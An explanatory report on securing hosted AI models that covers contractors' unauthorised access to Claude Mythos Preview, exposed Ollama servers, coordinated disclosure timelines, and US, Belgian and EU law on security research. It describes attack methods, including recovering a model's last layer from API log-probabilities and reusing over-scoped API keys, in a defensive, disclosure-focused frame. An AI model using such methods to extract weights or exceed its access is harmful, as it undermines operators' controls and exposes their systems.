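These controls are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic says they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how complete any control is.

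Anthropic expects the job to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and attackers are getting better tools. As companies check customers more carefully and make answers less useful for distillation, stealing the model file becomes more attractive by comparison. An operator that spends its whole budget on protecting the API may push the most capable thieves to target its storage instead.

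### How contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company gave access to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations for defensive security work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement.

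A group of unauthorized users guessed the web address of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model from the way the company had named earlier ones, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said it acted out of curiosity. Anthropic said it had found no effect on its core systems and no access beyond the vendor's environment.

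The August risk report probably describes the same incident more precisely. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose staff write and grade training examples, had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key that worked for models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The accounts are consistent, because a guessed address would have been of little use without credentials.

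Nobody took the weights or reached customer data. Anthropic responded fast, cutting off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip and closing the path the same day. But during the two weeks before the tip, anyone with that access could have been saving answers to train another model, so those weeks are a better measure of Anthropic's security than the speed of its response.

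The vendor platforms had a larger problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of their traffic, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. A test request of the kind described above would have exposed the gap on the first day. Anthropic had detailed controls on its main systems, but it later admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

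David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". That supports keeping the list of users short, but a shorter list wouldn't have stopped the contractors Anthropic described, who weren't on it. Their key worked on Mythos because nobody had restricted it to the models they were working on. Identity checks on paying customers wouldn't have helped either, since the contractors came in through a supplier.

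A vendor's key should therefore work only for named models, only from the vendor's own network, and only until the assignment ends. The company that owns the models can test this by using a contractor's key to request a model the contractor has no reason to use. It should run the test itself, because a vendor may not know which other models exist. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements cover the riskiest arrangements, but a data-labelling vendor can fall outside them and still hold a key that gives too much access.

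### When nobody can name the owner

Someone who finds Oxlode's open server can report it to Oxlode if they recognise the model's name. Most servers lack such a clue to their owner. insecurestack found about 7,600 open hosts in the EU and argues that European rules on cybersecurity and data protection can't work for them, because nobody can tell a student's project from an endpoint that processes a bank's customer data. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts it studied, depending on the method, and calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous.

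An endpoint can have a responsible owner even if a scanning database doesn't list one. Public internet addresses come in blocks registered to an organisation, usually with a contact for reporting abuse, and a hosting company knows which customer pays for a machine. The finder can send that company the address and the time of the observation and ask it to pass on a warning, without learning the owner's name. A regulator with the necessary powers can ask for the name.

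The next step depends on the network. A cloud provider can warn its customer, block the port or switch the machine off. An internet provider can write to a household, but SentinelLABS points out that the stronger measures often don't exist for home networks and small rented servers. The finder should not step in. The API would let a stranger delete the models and so end the exposure, but that would alter someone else's computer without permission and perhaps destroy the only copy of a private model.

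Cloud companies are the best place to start. The large ones host 32 per cent of the exposed servers in SentinelLABS's data, and hosts at smaller cloud and rented-server companies tend to stay up for a long time. The newsletter insecurestack counted 3,550 hosts in Germany alone. It blames providers such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH, which use tutorials and one-click templates to promote machines for running models but give customers little guidance on security. A provider that writes the template can ship it with the port closed. That would protect every new customer who used it, though it would bring some extra support requests from people who can't connect.

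Ollama's developers could go further, because their program runs on home machines that no cloud company controls. Its default settings are already safe, and the problem arises when a user changes them. Redis, a widely used database program, had the same problem. In 2016 it added a protected mode, which refuses connections from other machines when Redis runs with its default configuration and no password. With a similar mode in Ollama, Oxlode's engineer would have had to set a password or turn the protection off before the colleague could connect. Servers already online would stay open until their owners updated the program, and some owners have probably forgotten their servers exist.

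## Testing a hosted model and reporting a flaw

Anyone who finds an open server can warn its hosting company without accessing the server. Other flaws can be found only by testing, and testing another company's system can break the company's terms or the law. Security researchers have a standard procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who can fix it, agrees with them on a publication date, and publishes the details on that date.

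### From a suspicion to a published report

Suppose a programmer at a brokerage has a key for the endpoint of Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company. The key should only let her send claims. She notices that the endpoint also returns a list of stored files, one of which looks like the model's weights.

She should first look for rules of engagement, which list the systems a company lets outsiders test, the methods they may not use and the address for reports. Many companies publish these rules on a security page or in a file called security.txt at a standard place on their website. If Oxlode's rules cover its own software but not the hosting vendor's servers, she needs the vendor's permission too.

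She can test a good deal on her own equipment without anyone's permission. If she knows which serving program the vendor uses, she can install it at home with a worthless model and see whether an ordinary key produces the same list. If a test needs the live service, she should have permission and use her own account and data.

The programmer should stop once she has shown that the flaw exists. The list doesn't prove that a download would work, but the vendor can check that in a minute. If she downloads all 16 gigabytes herself, she may become the first person to copy the model. Anthropic's rules for outside researchers similarly allow only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and they forbid taking or deleting data, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026). She should keep a record of her requests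 and their times, but no model files and no other broker's claims. If she saw any such claims, she should say so in her report.

Next, she needs to work out who is affected. If the vendor chose a bad setting, she needs to tell the vendor and Oxlode. If the fault is in the serving program, she needs to tell its maintainers as well. Her report should contain the version, the steps that produce the fault, what she saw and where she stopped. She should send it to the security address and propose a date for publication. She should not ask for money in return for silence, which would be extortion.

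When several organisations have to release a fix together, they agree on a single date to publish the fix and the details of the flaw. The Linux company Red Hat says in *Security embargoes* that if the details leak early, it treats the agreement as broken and publishes immediately so that customers know about the risk. In the programmer's case, a fault in the serving program deserves a public report, because other operators have to check their own machines. A bad setting on one server may not need one, and she should not publish the server's address while the server is still open.

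### The 2024 report to OpenAI and Google

Carlini and colleagues followed this procedure when they found that they could calculate a model's last layer from the log-probabilities its API returned. They had known of the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a demonstration in November and notified the affected services in December. Google changed its API after a standard 90-day wait. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, so the notices probably went out in the first days of December. The team published its paper later in March, after both companies had made their changes.

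The researchers first tried the method on models that anyone can download, such as Pythia and LLaMA, where they could compare their results with the real weights. They then ran it on five OpenAI models, the only commercial models for which they had permission in advance. They measured the length of the hidden state in all five, but extracted the whole last layer of only the two oldest, to keep the other models' weights secure.

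OpenAI confirmed the lengths were correct. The team published them for three retired models, withheld them for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request, and destroyed the data it had collected. It had also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable to the method, because a variant might work against them.

A separate team led by Matthew Finlayson found the same flaw and soon published an estimate of the withheld number. Its 2024 paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, put the length for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of queries. Carlini's team could not publish its own figure, so readers can't compare the two. If Finlayson's team had finished two months earlier and published without warning anyone, OpenAI and Google would have had to change their APIs in a hurry.

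Most finders would struggle to repeat this. Nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so the team presumably knew whom to ask for permission and who could change an API. It also helped that OpenAI and Google ran the affected services themselves, so no customer had to install an update.

### When the maintainers do not answer

Researchers at the security company Striga had much more trouble reporting a flaw to Ollama. They found that its Windows version installed updates without checking that they were genuine. The researchers wrote to Ollama's published security address in late January 2026 and never got a reply, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. They received a single acknowledgement after writing to one maintainer's personal address.

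After five weeks, Poland's national computer emergency response team took over. Such teams mediate when a finder and a maintainer can't reach each other, and they can arrange a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that operators use to decide what to patch. CERT Polska (2026) published its notice on 29 April and said the maintainers had not supplied details of the flaws or the affected version range. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) dates the first report to 27 January, 92 days earlier.

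Other finders have had both better and worse results when reporting flaws to Ollama. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) gives the dates for the update flaws and for a memory flaw that the security company Cyera reported. The third Ollama case in the table comes from Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026).

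| Flaw | Reported | Details published | Fix at the time of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter recovery at OpenAI and Google | December 2023 | March 2024 | Both companies had changed their APIs |
| Ollama memory flaw | 2 February 2026 | Early May 2026 | In a release since 24 February |
| Ollama update flaws on Windows | 27 January 2026 | 29 April 2026 | None |
| Ollama flaw that lets a stranger crash the program | 28 May 2025 | 8 July 2026 | None; the only advice was to restrict who can reach the program |

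Ollama's maintainers fixed the memory flaw in 22 days, so they could act quickly on a report. It isn't clear why they ignored the others. They added a fix for the update flaws to the program's code on 11 May, 104 days after Striga's first report but 12 days after publication. As of 12 May, no release contained it. The order of events suggests that publicity helped, though one case can't prove that it caused the fix. In the crash case, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, waited more than 13 months and still had no fix to announce.

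Publication helped Ollama's users even before the fix, because they learned they could protect themselves by turning off automatic updates. It helped attackers less, since they would first have needed to control the response Ollama received when it checked for an update. The case for publishing would have been weaker if an attacker could have used the flaw on any Ollama server from anywhere and users had no way to protect themselves. So a finder who gets no reply should look for a workaround while waiting.

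The finder should also involve a national response team early. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company, which reports many flaws in other people's software, will now aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30. Under that rule, the Polish team would have received the Ollama case nearly three weeks sooner.

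### Thirty days or ninety

Two large reporters of flaws, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, decided in November 2026 to give owners less time. Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. It now publishes 90 days after the report in almost every case. That limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic is cutting its limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest.

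The main reason for both is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during the wait. If the chance of that is 1 per cent each day, the chance that someone has found it is 26 per cent after 30 days and 60 per cent after 90. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, the figures are 3 and 9 per cent. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery than before, but neither announcement includes a rate, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

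The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows how quickly a secret flaw can be rediscovered. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared fixes. Other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Microsoft then confirmed that attackers were using it. A shorter deadline would not have helped the distributors, who needed more time to write the fix.

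Once the finder publishes a flaw, every attacker can read about it. A shorter wait therefore helps users only if it makes owners fix flaws sooner, or if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. When Project Zero consulted software companies, they said a sudden change would expose users while companies were still improving their repair process. They also feared that companies would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline would stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in its change partly for these reasons.

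Short deadlines could hurt volunteers most. Anthropic says it will send a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, and allow more time for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't justify overriding a process that depends on people and trust.

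Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a flaw's details after a fix comes out. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before sharing full technical details, down from 45. The wait makes sense if some attackers still need the written explanation, and Silvanovich calls immediate exploitation an imperfect model of how attackers behave.

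The argument for a short wait is stronger for hosted models than for software that people install. An operator such as OpenAI can change its API for everyone on the same day, though it may need a few weeks to avoid breaking customers' software. Ollama's maintainers have to write a fix and then hope that everyone who runs the program installs it. The programmer who found Oxlode's file list shouldn't accept even a 30-day wait, because the vendor can withdraw the key's extra rights within minutes. She should ring the company if it doesn't answer her email that day.

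### What US law forbids

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It also forbids intentional damage, which would include deleting a stranger's model. A company that suffers a loss, usually of at least $5,000 in a year, can sue under the Act.

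In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed one's access. A Georgia police sergeant looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he did not violate the CFAA because he was entitled to use that database. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they get into files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract or written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

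After *Van Buren*, a customer who sends odd prompts with her own key is probably not committing a crime under the CFAA, even if the company's terms forbid them. The same goes for someone who calculates part of a model from numbers the API gives every customer. Getting past a password or using someone else's key carries much more legal risk. Oxlode's programmer falls in between, since her own key opened a list that nobody meant her to see. She could defend seeing the list once by accident more easily than going back for the files.

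A server with no password also poses a legal risk to people who find the flaw. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer under the CFAA after he and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so the ruling did not settle whether taking data from an open server is a crime. Auernheimer had taken far more data than he needed to prove the flaw, and his prosecution is another reason to stop early.

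The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make the kind of system tested safer. An open endpoint or a leak of weights is clearly a security flaw, but biased answers may not be. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it.

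### The ban on getting round access controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. It could apply to a finder who breaks the encryption on a serving program, but it is less clear whether the section protects model weights, which copyright may not cover. The section has a permanent exemption for security testing. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years, and since 2015 these have included one for good-faith security research. Both security exemptions require the owner's permission if the finder is testing someone else's computer.

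In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption to test AI systems for "trustworthiness", including whether they produce biased or sexually explicit content. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

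This reasoning gave researchers part of what they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three methods that the Office said do not by themselves break section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing rate limits. A company that threatens to sue a finder under section 1201 for using one of them now has a weak case.

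The same methods can still cause trouble under other laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. A finder who opens a new account after a ban could face the same argument. It would be safer to ask the company to restore the old account, or to continue the work on a model that anyone can download.

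New exemptions won't take effect before October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions. The Office has sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

A finder can also break a contract without committing a crime. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or trying to discover their underlying components, which would cover parameter recovery. A company can close the account of a finder who breaks its terms, and perhaps sue for its losses. Losing the account may be the bigger threat to a researcher who studies that company's models for a living. Getting permission in advance, as Carlini's team did from OpenAI, removes the risk of breach for the test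 that the permission covers.

### Protection by law in Belgium

Since 2023, a Belgian statute has protected people who find security flaws. They may look for vulnerabilities in the systems of organisations located in Belgium without asking first, provided they intend no harm and do only what is needed to prove the flaw. They must promptly report it to both the organisation and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority.

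If Oxlode and its vendor were Belgian, the programmer could confirm the flaw on the live server without waiting for permission, whereas in the United States she would have to rely on prosecutors' restraint and the company's goodwill. But Belgian law also requires a finder to get the centre's consent before publishing. That would prevent a reckless announcement, but it could delay a warning to users if a maintainer never replied and the centre was slow to agree. Belgian law gives no protection in another country's courts, so a finder needs to know where the organisation and its servers are.

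### What a company's promise can cover

A company can reduce these risks by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies offering general-purpose AI systems run reporting programmes that include this promise and accept a broad range of flaws. It also proposes standard report forms and rules of engagement, so that companies can reproduce flaws and sort reports more easily, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

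The shared system matters because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Carlini's team had to work out which services offered the vulnerable settings and then contact each one. Someone without industry contacts might have told only the company whose model they had tested. Carlini and HackerOne's Cohen are among the proposals' 34 authors.

HackerOne put part of this into practice with a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else sues. The safe harbour covers flaws that older security policies often leave out, such as unintended answers and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

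HackerOne also tells companies that they may not withdraw the protection afterwards or decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. This matters most when a report embarrasses the company. But adopting the safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers, so a finder still has to check that the model is one of them.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, by default in new programmes. Companies must opt in to the AI version, and neither HackerOne's announcement nor its guide names an AI developer that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to opt in. A finder can check whether a company has opted in by looking for the safe-harbour badge on its programme page.

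CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and commissions work from them, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. This gives those testers permission but does little for anyone else who notices a flaw. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. It helps to get a publication date in writing, because coordination could otherwise turn into an open-ended delay.

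A safe harbour also helps under the CFAA, since the Act's ban on access applies only to people who lack authorisation. But a company can authorise access only to systems it owns or controls. If Oxlode adopted HackerOne's terms, it could promise not to sue the programmer for testing its model, but it could not promise this on behalf of the hosting vendor or the cloud company that owns the machines. It also could not waive the privacy rights of a broker whose claims she happened to read, or stop a prosecutor who believed she had gone beyond the agreed test. She needs permission from both Oxlode and the vendor before she tests the live server, and the vendor should confirm that its contract with the cloud company allows the test.

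## Receiving a report, repairing the flaw and telling users

Once the programmer's report about the file list reaches Oxlode's hosting vendor, the vendor has to acknowledge it, reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, contain it and repair it. It then has to search its logs for earlier use of the flaw, replace exposed keys, tell customers and authorities, and publish what happened. The order can change. If the report is believable and the danger is serious, the vendor should contain the flaw before it finishes reproducing it, and a legal deadline may arrive before the repair is ready.

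### From the first reply to containment

An acknowledgement can be two sentences from a named person, with a date for the next message. Without an acknowledgement, the finder can't tell whether anybody is working on the problem. According to its own timeline, reproduced in GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Cyera reported the Ollama memory flaw on 2 February 2026 and sent a reminder on 13 February. The maintainers' first reply, on 25 February, included a proposed fix, though for 23 days Cyera had no way of knowing that anyone had read the report.

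Before changing anything, the vendor should save its logs and settings, because a restart or routine deletion could destroy evidence. It can then use an ordinary customer key to try to reproduce the flaw on a copy of the server, with a worthless model in place of the real one. If it can't reproduce the flaw, it should ask the finder for help before closing the report.

Standard severity scores are a rough guide to urgency. MITRE's CVE catalogue entry *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists two scores for the Ollama flaw, 9.1 (critical) under one version of the scale and 8.8 (high) under a newer one. A flaw in LMDeploy, another program for serving models, scored only 7.5, yet someone tried to exploit it within a day of a public notice. A general score also leaves out things the vendor knows, such as who can reach its server and what is on it. In Oxlode's case, any broker might be able to take the whole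 model, and nobody could get it back, so the vendor should act that day.

The vendor can switch off the list of files for everyone, because no broker needs it. Restricting the list to known customers would not help, because the programmer who found it is a known customer.

The choice is harder when customers depend on the feature. The LMDeploy flaw was in the code that fetches images from links in users' prompts. An outsider could use it to make the server contact machines on the operator's private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) advised operators who couldn't update to remove image links from incoming requests or turn off the models that read images.

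Suppose Oxlode had this flaw, and its brokers sent links to photographs of damaged cargo. If turning links off costs $4,000 a day and the repair takes three days, the total is $12,000. Keeping links on for brokers with contracts avoids that cost, but anyone who has stolen a broker's key can still use the flaw. If a successful attack would cost $2 million, keeping links on is cheaper only if the chance of a successful attack through a broker's account in those three days is below 0.6 per cent. Oxlode can't be confident that the chance is that small. It should turn links off for everyone and let brokers upload their photographs directly until the repair is ready.

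### Repairing one server or thousands

The vendor of a hosted service can fix a flaw for every customer at once. It should then test from outside, with an ordinary key, that the flaw is gone, and check for the same flaw in other copies of the service, such as test servers and older versions of the API.

Each Ollama operator has to hear about a fix, decide that it matters and install it. For operators who can't update yet, MITRE's stopgaps are the same network limits, credential checks and outbound limits that protect any open server. A careful operator would already have had them in place, and so would have depended much less on a timely warning.

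Updating once may not be enough, because large companies often start new servers from a stored image of an old one. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* warns that outdated images can spread the flaw to new machines. The memory fix came in version 0.17.1, but separate flaws in Ollama's Windows updater were still present in version 0.22.0, according to a co-founder of Striga quoted by The Hacker News. Windows users who had turned off automatic updates because of those flaws had to install later security fixes by hand.

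### Searching the logs and replacing keys

A repair doesn't address earlier intrusions, so the vendor should also search its logs back to the day the flaw appeared, which may be long before the report. Oxlode should look for other requests for the file list and for any transfer of about 16 gigabytes. Attacks on the Ollama flaw are harder to spot because, according to Indusface, they cause no crash and log no errors. Operators have to look for successful requests to create a model or to upload one to an unfamiliar address.

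If the logs are missing or too short, the operator should assume that someone exploited the flaw. An Ollama server's memory can hold API keys and other users' conversations. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) recommends installing the fix within 24 hours and replacing keys within a week, whereas Indusface says to replace them immediately. Indusface's advice is safer, because a stolen key works until someone cancels it. But the operator should block outside access first, or the new keys could leak too.

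Sysdig similarly advises replacing the cloud credentials of every publicly reachable LMDeploy server that ran a vulnerable version, even if there are no signs of an attack. It also recommends setting the cloud machine's credential service to require a session token, which an attacker could not obtain through this flaw. It considers this setting the most cost-effective protection against this type of flaw.

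### The 68 days after Ollama's fix

Cyera's timeline and MITRE's record show how long operators of Ollama went without a warning.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama sends Cyera a fix and asks it to request a CVE itself |
| 26 February | Cyera warns that users won't know the update is urgent, and suggests a security advisory on GitHub, the site that hosts Ollama's code |
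| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE |
| 26 April | Still without a CVE, Cyera asks Echo, another organisation that can assign one |
| 4 May | The CVE record appears |

Sources disagree on some of the dates. The security company Mondoo says the fix was released on 24 February, not 25 February. Cyera says the CVE was published on 1 May, 65 days after the fix, but the timestamp in MITRE's record is 4 May, 68 days after. The timestamp is probably more reliable, since Cyera's timeline also includes a message sent on 29 February, which did not exist in 2026. Cyera dates its own public account to 2 May, so some operators may have heard about the flaw shortly before the record appeared.

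Cyera asked for a CVE after five of the 68 days, then waited another 55 for MITRE. Echo took the remaining eight. Ollama's maintainers could have avoided the whole delay by publishing an advisory with the fix. An advisory doesn't need a CVE number, and GitHub can assign one, as it did for LMDeploy.

During those weeks, Ollama's release notes did not mark the update as a security fix, according to Indusface, and Mondoo says that scanners relying on CVE entries had nothing to flag. An operator that installed ordinary updates every three months had no reason to install this one sooner. The delay also reduced the evidence available to operators. An operator that kept logs for 30 days and learned of the flaw on 4 May could look back only to 4 April and could not check the first 38 days after the fix.

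The silence probably hid the flaw better from operators than from skilled attackers. Ollama's code is public, and the title of the change referred to ensuring that tensor sizes (the sizes of the blocks of numbers in a model file) were valid. Anyone who studied the change could have worked out the flaw.

It isn't known whether anyone exploited the flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry about 70 minutes after the CVE appeared, too early to be strong evidence. Some warnings came even later than the CVE. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database for the Go programming language, appears to describe the same flaw. It is dated 27 July, five months after the fix, and mentions only a possible crash, not the leak of data from memory.

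### How soon attackers used the LMDeploy notice

A researcher at Orca Security first reported the image-link flaw in LMDeploy, a project from Shanghai AI Laboratory, on 4 February 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-33626*. The project published an advisory on its own GitHub page on 18 April, the CVE followed on 20 April, and GitHub added the flaw to its main advisory list at 15:04 UTC on 21 April. About twelve and a half hours later, at 03:35 UTC, someone attacked a decoy server that Sysdig had set up. For an operator in Berlin, that gap ran overnight, from about 5 p.m. to just after 5:30 a.m.

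The intruder made ten requests in eight minutes, trying to collect cloud credentials and looking for databases on the private network. Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time. The advisory named the affected file and setting and described the missing check. Sysdig thinks that was enough for someone to build an attack, perhaps with an AI model's help.

Sysdig counts its 12 hours and 31 minutes from the last of the three notices. The interval is about 31 hours if counted from the CVE, and three and a half days if counted from the project's own advisory. Sysdig uses the last notice because the project-level ones are hard to search. But it set up the decoy only after an advisory was live, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere. A single attack on a decoy can't show how many real servers attackers reached, but it does show that monthly security updates are too slow for a server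 that strangers can reach.

Maintainers have a reason to say little about security fixes. Attackers may not notice an unlabelled fix among dozens of other changes, but if it is labelled as a security fix, they know which change to study. This argument gets weaker as AI makes it easy to examine every change. Operators who are not told about a flaw also cannot protect themselves, even when a simple stopgap exists.

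A maintainer should therefore announce a security fix on the day of its release, with the affected versions, the severity and a temporary workaround. The announcement can leave out the name of the faulty file and the sample code for a few weeks. For open-source software, this may gain operators only hours, but those hours matter if attacks begin overnight. Maintainers can also warn operators in advance. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, has announced the date and severity of important security releases several days ahead without describing the flaw, so that operators can have staff ready.

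The notice should also specify which installations have the flaw. Cyera's advisory said that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but MITRE's record contradicts this. Cyera may have meant Ollama's container image, which does listen for outside connections. Someone who read only one of these accounts could draw the wrong conclusion about their own server.

A hosted provider has less reason to hold back details after its repair, because no customer is still running the vulnerable version. It should first check whether other companies' services have the same flaw, as Carlini and colleagues did before publishing their work on parameter recovery. If customers' data may have leaked, the provider should tell them directly, before publishing the details. Customers can act on a short message listing what leaked, when, and which keys to replace, even if the investigation isn't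 finished.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE

A CVE works best for a flaw in a named program with numbered versions, because operators can check whether their version is affected, but many AI flaws don't fit that description.

| Flaw | Usual treatment | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in a serving program such as Ollama or LMDeploy | CVE | Everyone who runs an affected version |
| Bug in a service that one company hosts | CVE if the company chooses to assign one | The company, and customers if their data leaked |
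| Wrong setting on one server | No CVE | That server's operator |
| API that returns enough numbers for parameter recovery | Usually no CVE, because the software works as designed | Each company that offers the API |
| Prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Usually no CVE, unless it also exposes data or software | The model's developer |

The CVE catalogue can include flaws in AI systems and hosted services. In 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, a flaw that could make its hosted Copilot assistant leak a user's data, although Microsoft had already fixed the service and customers had nothing to install. The CVE gave customers a name for the problem and a reason to ask whether it had affected them.

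People who find a flaw can request a CVE number from several organisations. OSV's *CVE-2025-1975* (2025) records that Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, assigned the number for an earlier Ollama flaw. Cyera waited 55 days and could have tried a second organisation much sooner.

Most scanners won't detect a flaw that has no CVE, so the provider has to contact affected users itself. If Oxlode's vendor used the same bad setting for 30 other customers, those customers wouldn't find it in any catalogue. The vendor would have to check all 30 servers and write to each customer.

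### What European law has required since September 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a network or device. Its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has found doesn't qualify. The Act would probably not have shortened the Ollama delay, because nobody had evidence of an attack.

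Most hosted models fall outside the Act. It covers software that people download, install or otherwise operate themselves, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software run remotely for users is generally not included. But a remote server can count as part of a product. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, says this happens when the processing takes place at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its responsibility.

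If Oxlode sells only API access, the Act probably doesn't apply to its model. If it also sells surveyors in the EU a phone app that sends photographs to the model, the app is a product and the model's server probably counts as part of it. Using an outside hosting vendor wouldn't change that, because, according to the compliance company Sorena, the test in the Commission's draft guidance was who designed the software, not who ran it. If the app were built on another company's general-purpose model, that model usually wouldn't count as part of the product, since the draft normally excluded general-purpose outside services. The final guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the Act applies.

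Orrick says an individual who gives a program away has no duties for it, but a company that uses a free program to make money from other products or services may count as a manufacturer. Ollama's developer could qualify because it sells a hosted service alongside its free program. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it can have lighter duties as "stewards", including some reporting.

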